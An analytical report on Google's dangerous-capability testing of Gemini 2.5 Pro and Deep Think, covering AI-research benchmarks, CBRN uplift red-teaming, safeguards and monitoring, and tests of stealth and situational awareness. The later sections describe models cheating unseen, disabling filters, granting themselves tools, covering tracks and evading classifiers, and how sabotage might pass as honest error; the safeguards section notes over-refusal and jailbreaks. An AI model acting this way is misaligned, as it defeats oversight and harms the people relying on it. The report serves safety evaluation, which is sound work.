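Google used the Research Engineering Benchmark (RE-Bench) to test whether 2.5 Pro could speed up or automate AI research. The benchmark has seven tasks, such as making a training program run faster without changing the resulting model. Google left out two that require internet access.

Because the tasks use different units, the testers convert each result to a common scale:

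normalised score = (*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ)

Here *y* is the model's result, *y*ₛ is the result of the poor but working solution the model starts with, and *y*ᵣ is the result of the task creator's good reference solution. In a made-up example, the starting program takes 200 seconds, the reference program 100 seconds and the model's program 127 seconds. The model's score is then (127 − 200) / (100 − 200), or 0.73. A model that improves nothing scores 0 and one that equals the reference scores 1. Human experts achieve scores above 1.

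In the May card, Google gave the March version an average normalised score of 0.73, after recalculating its results with METR's method. A few pages later, the card still includes the claim that the model achieves "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average. Google most likely forgot to update this sentence, but both figures could be correct, because METR's method takes the best of many runs and the sentence may describe a typical run. Either way, 0.73 does not mean 73 per cent of human expert performance, because the score is measured against the reference solution, not the experts.

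A model can attempt the same task many times. Google allowed a total of 32 hours per task, which it divided in the June report into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It did more runs than that, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 or 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. For one task it used the average instead, because the model was not shown its score and so could not have picked its best run.

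With this method, 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50 and 125 per cent of the best human-written solutions, surpassing them on two tasks. One task was to build a language model without division or exponentiation, which rules out the usual design. In one attempt, 2.5 Pro used ideas from MLP-Mixer, a less common type of network described in the research literature. Google commented that the model's knowledge of the literature had taken the place of creativity.

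These results did not trigger an alert, because Google had set the threshold above human performance. A high threshold is defensible for Machine Learning R&D Autonomy Level 1, which requires a model to automate the entire AI research process. The benchmark covers only a small part of that process, and a model that excels at eight-hour exercises may still be unable to run a months-long project.

This conclusion is harder to defend for Uplift Level 1, which requires AI progress to accelerate substantially, for example to twice its earlier rate. Google has no separate test for that level, but argues that a model below the autonomy threshold probably cannot speed up a significant part of research either. However, a model that matches human experts on tasks of several hours could save researchers a great deal of time and still fall below a threshold set higher than that. In the May card, Google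 had supported the same conclusion by citing the model's "poor median performance" relative to experts. That argument became less convincing as the scores rose, and Google's verdict on Uplift Level 1 was only "likely no".

Deep Think averaged 0.96, almost equal to the reference solutions. Google nevertheless described its performance as broadly similar to 2.5 Pro's, better on some tasks and worse on others, and below the alert threshold. The increase from 2.5 Pro's 0.73 looks too large for that description. One explanation is that 0.73 is the March version's average and later versions did better, but the text of Google's June report gives no average for them.

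Cheating can also distort scores like these, for instance when a model finds a way to raise its score without doing the task. Google checked the best, median and worst RE-Bench runs of 2.5 Pro and found no obvious cheating. It made similar spot checks on Deep Think, partly using 2.5 Pro, and found no invalid experiments.

### What Google knew about 2.5 Pro in March

In the May card, Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had led it to expect 2.5 to stay below the critical levels even before it had any of these results. That inference holds only if 2.5 had not improved on 2.0 by more than the safety buffer, and Google had to assume this until someone tested 2.5.

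Gemini 2.5 Pro was a difficult case for that assumption, because a prediction based on an older model is least reliable when its successor makes a large advance. In the June report, Google wrote that it had run its full set of evaluations because 2.5 Pro showed "marked improvements across the board" over 2.0 Pro. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, says that less predictable improvements require wider safety margins. Google evidently did not regard Gemini 2.0's results as a substitute for testing 2.5 Pro, though it has never said whether it finished those tests before the launch.

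*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the more basic objection that developers cannot justify assuming a model will show milder warning signs well before it becomes dangerous. The expected signs might appear later than developers think, or not at all, and tests of current models cannot predict a sudden advance in later ones. But the paper makes an exception for misuse, where sufficiently thorough tests could detect a dangerous ability even if it appeared suddenly. Developers would have to test the new model itself to detect it, and the tests would protect the public only if they came before the release.

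As far as one can tell from Google's later tests, the prediction was correct, because 2.5 Pro did not reach a critical level. But the prediction did not cover alerts. A model can start from a safe score, cross an alert threshold and still stay below the critical level, as 2.5 Pro did on cyberattacks. If Google relied on Gemini 2.0 at the launch, it did not yet know that 2.5 Pro would require a response plan, and it lost weeks it could have used to speed up work on safeguards.

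Outsiders had even less information, though slightly more than critics assumed. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues published the cyber results for Gemini 2.0 Flash and concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Woodside overlooked this paper in complaining that Google had published no dangerous-capability results since June 2024. But the paper covers a smaller model in a single domain, so readers could not have learned much from it about the risks of 2.5 Pro.

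### What outside testers found

Google also paid a small number of independent groups to test 2.5 Pro. According to *Gemini 2.5*, they included companies and civil society organisations, which Google chose for their expertise but did not name. Each group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. Google's specialists then reviewed the raw material, rated the severity of the model's answers and noted whether any crossed a critical level. Google made the final assessment and decided what to publish.

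The groups had access to the 6 May version through Google AI Studio for several weeks. They could send prompts and read answers, but could not examine the model's inner workings. They could switch off the safety filters, as any AI Studio user can, but this would not have removed any refusals that Google had trained into the model. A poor answer could therefore mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that its training kept it from answering fully.

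To test chemical and biological risks, specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a defined mission and limited time and resources. They used the model to draw up a plan, and graders assessed whether it was scientifically and practically feasible. In some scenarios, the model gave detailed and often accurate information, including help with experiments and problem solving, but the steps were too general to enable an attacker. This exercise is closer to a real attack than separate questions are, because it tests whether the parts of a plan fit together. It also covered chemistry, for which Google otherwise had only multiple-choice results.

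Another group tested radiological and nuclear risks with broad single questions and longer conversations on the most sensitive topics. It found the model's answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Google's experts had been somewhat more impressed, crediting the model with "detailed technical knowledge" in these areas. The group did not measure uplift, so its finding supports Google's conclusion only indirectly.

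For cyberattacks, the testers built simulated company networks with realistic vulnerabilities, incomplete information and active defences. They examined whether the model could improve an attacker's skills or speed up repetitive work. They described it as capable, and markedly more so than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison is useful because Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and Google defines Cyber Uplift Level 1 relative to that year's AI tools. But Google published no figures from these tests, so readers cannot tell how far the increase went towards a tenfold reduction in cost.

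The outside groups tested the May preview, not the final model. Between those versions, the number of hard challenges solved in Google's own benchmark tests rose from 4 to 6, though extra attempts or chance may explain some of the increase. The outside findings are therefore most useful as a check on the preview, and they came too late to inform the decision to release 2.5 Pro in March.

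## Deep Think reaches the CBRN alert threshold and is released with safeguards

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is in the same family as 2.5 Pro but uses more computing power on each question. It produces many ideas in parallel, compares them, and can revise or combine them before answering. Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. A slower version that reasons for hours about hard problems had just reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The version Google released on 1 August is faster and reaches bronze-medal level, according to Google's launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*.

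In August only subscribers to Google AI Ultra could use Deep Think. The subscription cost $250 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025), and included a fixed number of Deep Think prompts a day. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. It also planned to offer Deep Think to trusted testers within weeks through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Far fewer people could use Deep Think than 2.5 Pro, which Google had opened to all its free users within days of its release. But charging a fee doesn't screen out malicious users, and an attacker with few resources could probably afford one month.

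Google ran its full set of frontier safety tests on Deep Think because it saw "exceptional differences" from 2.5 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, Deep Think scored 34.8 per cent and 2.5 Pro 21.6 per cent. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7 per cent and 2.5 Pro 31.6 per cent. When Google revised 2.5 Pro in May, it had relied on older results for most risks, but it could not reasonably do that again with gains this large.

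Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think, which had a slightly different prompt for the model's reasoning and a server set-up less suited to long answers. Google did not believe that these differences affected its conclusions.

### The evidence on CBRN weapons

Deep Think outscored every earlier Gemini model on all three multiple-choice benchmarks Google had used for 2.5 Pro, including an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) notes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that leading models already beat almost all expert virologists on that test, even on questions from the experts' own specialties. Google needed to know whether an amateur could use the model to get through the practical stages of an attack, and a few more points added little evidence on that question.

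Google's specialists also graded Deep Think's answers to the open-ended questions they had put to earlier models. Its answers were often more detailed than those models' answers and sometimes more accurate, and in some areas they were precise, realistic and possibly usable. But the verdict was the same as for 2.5 Pro: the model did not consistently or completely get a user past the bottlenecks. If Google's internal tests had ended there, as they had for 2.5 Pro, Google might well not have raised an alert.

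For Deep Think, however, Google added a red-teaming exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. They worked through specific scenarios, considering everything an attacker with few resources would need from beginning to end. Google chose the scenarios based on early signs from its regular tests and the model's current performance. It then asked the experts how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches.

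Google names this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for concluding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

Outside groups were running their own tests, but they had only interim results when Google launched the model. They found that Deep Think distilled complex questions well, planned better than its predecessors, and sometimes gave answers specific enough to act on. Its answers also varied and occasionally included errors that only an expert would notice. These errors matter because the critical level concerns attackers with few resources. An amateur might follow a wrong step and fail, while an expert who could correct it would need the model less, so the errors limit the danger for as long as models keep making them.

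### How far to trust the experts' estimates

The decisive evidence was therefore a survey of opinion. Google reported no trial measuring whether real amateurs do better with Deep Think. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes how to run such a human uplift trial. People attempt a difficult task with a model's help, and testers measure how far they get. The paper says these trials are most useful when other tests cannot show how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker. Participants can't build a weapon, so they would have to do harmless tasks that need similar skills, and someone would still have to judge what success at those tasks implies. By 2026 Google DeepMind was using randomised controlled trials as well as expert red-teaming, according to AI News.

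According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), AI companies' safety frameworks largely require an uplift study to test non-experts and show that the model's help lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The uplift must also be statistically significant and large enough to matter. Google's exercise met none of these requirements. Its participants were experts imagining what amateurs could do, the uplift they described covered only some stages of an attack, and Google published no figures.

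Google used this evidence only to conclude that the model had come close enough to the critical level to need a response. It would be weak proof that the model had reached that level, but waiting for a full trial before raising an alert would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

The panel of fifteen was also small. If nine members had judged the uplift substantial, the true share of experts with that opinion could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent, even if Google had picked the panel at random from all the world's experts. CBRN covers four kinds of weapon, so perhaps only a few of the fifteen specialised in any one of them. The eight internal experts could have biased the result in either direction. They may have felt some pressure not to delay a launch, but they may also have known better than outsiders how to get good answers out of the model. Google doesn't say whether the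 internal and external experts agreed.

The disagreement about attacks without the model is a more serious problem. Suppose one expert thinks an amateur without AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, another thinks 1 in 100, and both believe the model doubles the chance. They would give the same answer when Google asked how much more likely the attacker was to succeed, but the second thinks the model adds a hundred times as much risk as the first does. The critical level requires a "substantial increase in ability", and Google has not said whether it measures the increase in relative or absolute terms, so experts could agree that an increase is substantial while disagreeing greatly about how much risk it adds.

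The comparison with web searches fits Google's definition of the critical level fairly well, because Google defines CBRN uplift relative to using no generative AI. This assumes that the searches return no AI-written answers. The comparison may exaggerate the uplift a little, since an attacker without AI can also use textbooks and journals. It also cannot show how much Deep Think added to what people could already get from 2.5 Pro or competitors' models, which is needed to estimate the extra risk from releasing it.

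Google had good reason to keep the scenarios secret, since publishing them could enable misuse, but outsiders cannot judge whether the experts examined the attacks that matter most. Google also picked scenarios that already looked worrying, so the finding does not show how much the model helps with CBRN weapons in general. That hardly matters for an alert, because one dangerous path is enough to warrant one.

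### Alert reached, critical level undetermined

Google said that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but it had not confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, CBRN Uplift Level 1. It wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level and that it needed further study to decide.

Google could rule out the critical level for 2.5 Pro but not for Deep Think, which is more serious than the alert itself. The lack of confirmation that Deep Think had reached that level is almost no information by itself, because the same was true of 2.5 Pro and every model before it. An alert normally warns about some later model, as 2.5 Pro's cyber alert did, but in this case the model that might have reached the critical level was the one Google was about to release. The Decoder wrongly reported that Deep Think "may have" reached the alert threshold, when the uncertainty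 was about the critical level.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes an inability safety case, which argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability, from a control safety case, which argues that safeguards will stop people from misusing a model that has one. Google's defence of 2.5 Pro on CBRN weapons was an inability case. Deep Think might have had the capability, so Google needed a control case. This is what Stein-Perlman means by "load-bearing". Google had filtered dangerous requests before, but its claim that the models were safe from severe misuse had not depended on how well the filters worked.

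The framework has no procedure for a model that may have reached a critical level. Google treated Deep Think as though it had reached one, and called this a precautionary approach. The choice makes sense because needlessly refusing some scientists' requests would do far less harm than offering anyone with a subscription significant help towards a mass casualty event.

Google could also have waited until it and the outside testers had finished their studies, and it has not explained why it didn't. One defence of not waiting depends on the safeguards already in place being strong enough for a model at the critical level. If they are, a finding that Deep Think had reached that level would have changed little, because it would have required no further safeguards.

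### What the safeguards do

Google's safeguards start from threat modelling. Its own specialists and outside partners worked out how an attacker with few resources might try to cause mass casualties, and identified the steps that are both highly complex and crucial to success. Google can then concentrate on blocking help with those steps and leave most of biology and chemistry open to students and researchers. Mistakes in the threat models carry over into the safeguards, so if the experts underestimated how much a model helps with some step, the safeguards for that step will probably be too weak.

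Google blocks dangerous answers with what it calls model-level and system-level interventions, but does not describe them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes model-level measures as changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse, and system-level measures as controls around the finished model, such as monitoring and access restrictions. The paper acknowledges that refusal training has limits. People have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, and there is evidence that such training mostly changes the first few words of an answer and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A separate filter helps because an attacker who jailbreaks the model must still get the answer past the filter.

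These measures can make Deep Think less useful to ordinary users. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points below 2.5 Pro on Google's automated test of following instructions while staying safe, and Google says the model sometimes refuses harmless requests. Google doesn't say whether the CBRN safeguards contributed to this.

Google also counts its rate limits as a safeguard, because they slow down anyone searching for a jailbreak. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who needed 1,000 attempts and had ten prompts a day would take 100 days. Without a limit, a program could make the same attempts in an afternoon. More accounts would speed up the search, but each would cost another $250 a month. Google may have introduced the limits mainly to save computing power, since parallel reasoning uses a lot of it, but they still slow attackers down.

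Usage monitoring has two tiers. An automated system flags possible misuse, and then human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, read the flagged prompts and answers. Human review is necessary because real attackers are rare. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and that the automated system catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would flag about 1,010 conversations, of which only ten would be dangerous. If Google automatically closed every flagged account, most of the people who lost access would be scientists and students.

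The monitoring runs offline, after the model has answered. This lets Google use slower, more powerful methods, but the monitoring cannot stop the first dangerous answer. Google argues that creating a CBRN weapon would take a long time and many interactions with the model, so monitoring would have many chances to catch an attacker. If each interaction independently had a 5 per cent chance of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag in 50 interactions would be 92 per cent.

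The monitor's chances to catch an attacker are not independent, because wording that escapes it once will probably escape it again. An attacker could also use Deep Think only for the hardest steps and other sources for the rest, which would give the monitor few chances. Google's emphasis on bottlenecks suggests that a few answers could matter much more than all the others.

When reviewers confirm "egregious" misuse, Google may disable the user's account. The user keeps any information they already got from the model, and can try another account or another company's model. Google mentions no further step, such as informing the police.

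Google also has red teams that attack the safeguards, whereas the fifteen experts studied what the model could do for an attacker. The red teams look for jailbreaks that work on a single question and for universal ones that work on many. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous because an attacker could use it to get help with a whole project without finding a new jailbreak for each step. Google uses the red teams' results to improve the safeguards but has not published those results. It doesn't say how long the teams tried or whether they ever succeeded.

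These safeguards would not restrain someone who had stolen the model's weights. Google says its security is already aligned with RAND security level 2, as its framework recommends for this critical level. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that the company follows RAND's security principles, not the concrete measures RAND also lists. Two companies could therefore both claim level 2 with rather different protections.

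Stein-Perlman finds Google's claim to have reached level 2 "totally credible" but thinks the level is too low. He wants level 3 for models like Deep Think because criminals could steal the weights and publish them or otherwise let them spread. Google leaves this danger out of its reasoning for level 2.

### The unpublished safety case

Google argued in an internal safety case that these safeguards were sufficient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which ties it to a given use in a given environment. The environment matters for Deep Think because people using the app type a limited number of prompts a day, while a customer's software might send far more requests through an API. The mathematicians had a slower and stronger version of the model, for which Google reported no separate safety results. Google has not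 said which of these uses the safety case covers.

Google based the safety case on the safeguards and the red-teaming results, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. The council also makes the release decisions, so it presumably found the safety case adequate. Google does not say whether the council asked for changes or set conditions, or whether its members disagreed. It also gives no figure for the remaining risk. Google wrote that the safeguards "address the risks we have identified", which could be consistent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misuse or a one-in-a-million chance.

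People outside Google could check very little of this.

| What Google reported | What an outsider could check in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Higher scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks | Anyone with the questions could try them in the app, but the safeguards might block some answers |
| Substantial uplift in some stages of an attack | Nothing, because Google withheld the scenarios and the experts' estimates |
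| Interventions that prevent dangerous answers | Users could find individual failures, but could not show that the safeguards work in general |
| Two-tier monitoring and account enforcement | Nothing, because Google gave no number of flagged conversations or disabled accounts |
| Security aligned with RAND level 2 | Nothing in detail, because Google published no audit |
| A safety case that the council reviewed before launch | Nothing, because Google published neither the text nor a summary |

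In the launch post, Google mentioned "frontier safety evaluations" and "planned mitigations for critical capability levels" in one sentence but said nothing about CBRN weapons. Readers had to open the model card to learn about those, so even someone who followed the launch closely could have missed the issue.

Stein-Perlman complained later that month that the card had "almost no information about its safeguards". He wrote that Google uses classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, but had not even said that they block bad outputs, let alone how robust they are. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had done better because they had given reasonable outlines of their plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were hard to defeat, though neither had published a complete and valid safety case. He found the claims of Elon Musk's xAI dubious.

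His criticism is a little too harsh on one point, because Google did say that its interventions prevent the model from giving dangerous answers, though it didn't say how. Google also has a legitimate reason to be vague about the method, since a detailed description of a filter would help people get round it. But it could have reported how many hours its red teams had spent and whether they had found a universal jailbreak without telling anyone how to write one.

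Stein-Perlman complained even though he did not think Deep Think was very dangerous. He considers misuse through a company's own service a relatively small problem that developers largely know how to solve, and he worries more about stolen weights and AI systems that pursue their own goals. He argues that how companies handle an easy problem indicates how honest and prepared they will be with harder ones. By that standard, what Google withheld matters more than any harm Deep Think was likely to do.

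### Whether abilities had jumped

In June, Google judged that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach the critical CBRN level. Just over six weeks later, it released Deep Think, which belongs to the same model family and might have reached that level. On the face of it, this counts against approximate continuity, the premise that general AI abilities improve without large jumps.

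On an invented scale with the alert threshold at 80 and the critical level at 100, 2.5 Pro would have scored at most 79, because it raised no CBRN alert. If Deep Think had reached 100, it would have gained at least 21 points, more than the 20-point buffer allowed for. So either Deep Think had not reached 100, 2.5 Pro was more capable than its score indicated, or the models had improved faster than Google expected.

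Deep Think may well have been below the critical level. Google never said that the model had reached it, and Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that none of the company's models had yet done so. If Deep Think was below the level, the June forecast was right, though Google could not know this when it released the model.

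Google may also have underestimated 2.5 Pro. It wrote in the August card that its evolving tests had improved its ability to find areas of significant uplift. It reported no comparable exercise with 2.5 Pro, and the same fifteen experts might have found substantial uplift in that model too. Stein-Perlman argues that Google had never shown that 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities. On the tests that Google repeated, the change from 2.5 Pro to Deep Think looks gradual, with somewhat higher scores and somewhat better answers. Google would have had to put both models through the same exercise to separate progress in the model from progress in the testing.

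A related question is how hard the testers pushed 2.5 Pro. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that tests should draw out the abilities a motivated attacker could reach, for example by spending more computing power on each answer, as Deep Think's parallel reasoning does. The Olympiad scores suggest that a determined user could not have got similar results from 2.5 Pro by asking it many times and choosing the best answer. The 31.6 per cent for 2.5 Pro is already a best-of-32 result, while Deep Think scored 60.7 per cent without any such selection. Google's new training evidently contributed something that repeated attempts could not, at least in mathematics, but no comparable figures exist for CBRN.

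Even if the improvement was real and fast, Google can say that it fits the premise, because the premise concerns inputs, not time, and Deep Think used more computing power per answer, new training techniques and new data. But if every new technique counts as an input, hardly any improvement could contradict the premise. The paper says that a radically different training technique could bring a discontinuous improvement, but describes this as unlikely.

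Google's competitors provide stronger evidence of gradual progress. Anthropic released a model in May 2025 that it said might have dangerous biological abilities, and OpenAI did the same in July. In August, xAI said much the same about a model it had released the month before. Four companies, including Google, reached this point within about three months, which looks more like a steady advance across the industry than a leap by Deep Think. The companies may also have influenced one another, since admitting to such a finding is easier once a competitor has done so.

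The paper also offers a more practical standard, which is that a developer can cope with sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Deep Think's improvement does not look too large, because 2.5 Pro had already given a little help and Deep Think still did not get users reliably past the bottlenecks. It less clearly meets the other two conditions. Google had found 2.5 Pro's own advance striking enough to run a full set of tests, so Deep Think's was the second such advance in a few months. Deep Think also improved in mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time, although its cyber and AI research results remained below the critical levels.

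The buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level did not give Google time to prepare for CBRN risks, which is its main purpose. When 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the critical level still seemed some months away, and Google sped up its work on safeguards. But the assessment that triggered the CBRN alert also found that the model might already have reached the critical level. Google still had safeguards ready on the day of the launch. It described them as "planned" and its security as already at the recommended level, so at least some of the work had probably begun before the alert.

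The rule requiring extra tests after an exceptional increase in ability did work. Google followed it and learned of the possible CBRN risk before any subscriber could use the model. The rule depends on someone noticing the increase before the tests, which was easy with a model that had nearly doubled its predecessor's Olympiad score. A model that had improved mainly in laboratory biology might not have stood out. Google had also given earlier versions of Deep Think to trusted testers before August. Because it did not date its CBRN tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers had access before Google knew what the model could do.

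## Tests for deceptive alignment in both models

Google's tests for deceptive alignment measure what a model could do against the people who run it. Both 2.5 Pro and Deep Think scored below the critical levels. But a low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability being tested, and outside reviewers have since disputed how much can be concluded from these scores.

### Two abilities and two levels

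Google looks for a combination of two abilities, situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the environment the model runs in, such as its tools and the settings that restrict them. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model that knew its restrictions but lacked stealth would probably get caught breaking them, and a stealthy model would need situational awareness to know what to hide and from whom.

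A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without added safeguards. It reaches Level 2 when Google cannot rule this out even with monitoring, so a model below Level 1 is also below Level 2.

The CBRN level describes what a model can do, and Google could launch Deep Think without knowing whether the model had reached it. The instrumental reasoning levels depend partly on what Google can rule out. On a strict reading, uncertainty therefore counts towards reaching Level 1, and low scores keep a model below it only if the tests are good enough to rule out the danger.

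In version 2 of the framework, Google allows either an inability case or a control case. The control case here is an argument that an automated monitor would catch the model, and a red team has to attack the monitor in a "control evaluation" to support it. Once neither argument works, the model counts as Level 2. Google relied on the inability case for both 2.5 Pro and Deep Think.

### What the models could do

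In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as it can while following the company's rules. It can resolve more by cheating, but it has to do so without an overseer catching it. Google compares the model's score with the scores of people who did the same challenge.

The situational awareness challenges test whether a model can reason about its own setup and change it to reach a goal. For example, a model that has to write an angry email may need to turn off a profanity filter. Google gave 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge, with scaffolding that had it reason in writing and reflect on its plans.

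| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth challenges passed | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4, with a fifth left out |
| Situational awareness challenges passed | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Not reached | Not reached |

2.5 Pro did moderately well on stealth. It succeeded in about 45 per cent of attempts at the Decision Sabotage challenge and about 35 per cent at Oversight Pattern, which is similar to human performance, and rarely succeeded at the other three. It did poorly on situational awareness, failing every attempt at 8 of the 11 challenges. Its best result was on Disabled Tool, where it had to change its configuration to give itself access to more tools. Google reported a success rate of 46 per cent on this challenge in the May card and 42 per cent in June. With 50 attempts,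 those rates represent 23 and 21 successes, and a score of 42 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 29 to 56 per cent.

Passing an awareness challenge evidently takes more than one success, because 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once on three of them but passed only two. It would have passed three under the rule Google uses for hacking exercises, where one success in many attempts is enough. The stricter rule is defensible because a model that tries to evade oversight and fails may not get another chance. But because the rules differ, the totals for the two domains don't measure the same thing.

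Google left out one stealth challenge that earlier models had solved and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too, which would give Deep Think two passes out of five, the same as 2.5 Pro. But the two models passed different sets of challenges. Deep Think matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and came close to it on Cover Your Tracks, both of which 2.5 Pro had done badly on. Deep Think made little progress on the remaining two. Since 2.5 Pro had passed two challenges and Google left out only one, Deep Think apparently failed at least one that 2.5 Pro had passed. Google doesn't comment on this. Chance may explain it, or a change in the challenge or the scaffolding.

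Google judged Deep Think's situational awareness to be similar to that of earlier models and saw no "concerning levels" of it. The model made meaningful progress on three challenges and struggled with most of the others.

The comparison with the previous generation is even weaker, because Google had improved the challenges so much since testing Gemini 2.0 that it considers the two sets of results incomparable. So when Google said the 2.0 tests had given it confidence about 2.5, it was relying, in this domain, on tests it had since replaced. In June, Google also applied its conclusion to every version of 2.5 Pro up to the 17 June version, although the scores came from the March model.

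### What 50 failures in a row can rule out

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of failing 50 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 5.8 per cent. So after 50 failures, Google can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 6 per cent. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail all 50 attempts about 60 per cent of the time.

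This limit applies to each challenge separately. For 95 per cent confidence about all eight together, the limit for each rises to nearly 10 per cent. If all eight measured the same skill at the same difficulty, the results could be pooled as 400 failures in a row, and the limit would fall below 1 per cent.

How much a success rate of a few per cent matters depends on how often the model can try and whether anyone notices its failures. A model that made 1,000 attempts a day with a 1 per cent success rate would succeed about ten times. Its 990 failures would reveal what it was doing if each looked suspicious, but a failed awareness challenge often looks like an unfinished task.

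About 3,000 failed attempts in a row would bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that industries such as aviation typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can establish this by testing behaviour alone. By the same arithmetic, showing a probability that low would take about three billion failed attempts in a row. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Google, because the aviation figure refers to the disaster itself, while passing an awareness challenge is at most one step towards a disaster.

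### The argument from inability

In this literature, scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers have relied mainly on inability arguments to show that current systems cannot cause a catastrophe. It distinguishes a model's inability to scheme from its inability to do serious harm.

Google argues that its models are unable to scheme because a model needs both awareness and stealth to seriously undermine control, and the tests show that its models lack at least one of them. The argument is attractive because it does not require knowing a model's motives, which are hard to measure and which a model would have reason to conceal if they were bad.

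The argument is that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, so showing that it lacks one is enough. In June Google said the risk of severe harm was low because of the models' "limited situational awareness". Citing awareness rather than stealth fits the scores, since 2.5 Pro had equalled humans on two stealth challenges. The argument therefore depends mostly on the eleven awareness challenges, which Barrett and colleagues find the narrowest part of the tests.

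Each member of that team of six spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case that Google DeepMind published for 2.5 Pro. They praised Google DeepMind for setting out the argument clearly and releasing its tests. They found moderate support for the claim that 2.5 Pro does badly on the particular challenges Google devised, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use.

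### Does a model need both abilities?

Barrett and colleagues think a model might do severe harm with only awareness or only stealth. A model with little awareness could get the relevant information from users, who routinely paste internal documents into prompts. A model with little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight.

The reviewers also dispute how much stealth a model would need. Google argues in its safety case that it would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. As a counterexample, the reviewers cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. Their other main example is weaker, because the trading firm Knight Capital's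 2012 software error cost a little over $460 million, less than the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

CrowdStrike's update was an accident, so it cannot show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But a model that wanted to do damage might only have to make its sabotage look like an honest mistake, which takes much less stealth than the best humans have. It would still have to know which change would cause the damage, whether it worked this out itself or its users told it. The objection therefore lowers the amount of stealth a dangerous model would need, but has little effect on its need for some awareness.

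The framework sets a lower threshold than the safety case does. Level 1 requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight, so a model could fall short of the best humans, as the safety case requires, and still have enough stealth for Level 1.

### Few kinds of challenge

Barrett and colleagues count Google's eleven awareness challenges as about three distinct tests. They say that nine follow the same pattern, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two concern a broken tool and information in log files.

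The overlap greatly affects how much the failures prove. For example, a model without situational awareness might fail a challenge 95 per cent of the time, while a model that has it might still fail 60 per cent of the time because it handles files clumsily. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, one failure would raise the probability that the model lacks situational awareness to only 61 per cent. Nine independent failures would raise it to about 98 per cent, but if the same clumsiness caused all nine, the last eight would add almost no evidence.

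Counted by kind, Deep Think had some success in at least two of the three kinds of challenge, because it made progress on Disabled Tool, which involves configuration, and on Read Logs. It still failed most of the configuration challenges. But skills that overlap this much could improve together, so one advance in handling configuration files might let a model pass several challenges on which it scored zero in the previous round of tests.

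The reviewers consider Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion the most informative stealth challenges. They think the two that 2.5 Pro passed are poor measures of stealth, since success at Decision Sabotage depends more on persuasion. This makes 2.5 Pro's passes less worrying and helps Google's case for that model, but not for Deep Think, which came close to human performance on Cover Your Tracks. The human scores are uncertain, because few people took the challenges and their results varied.

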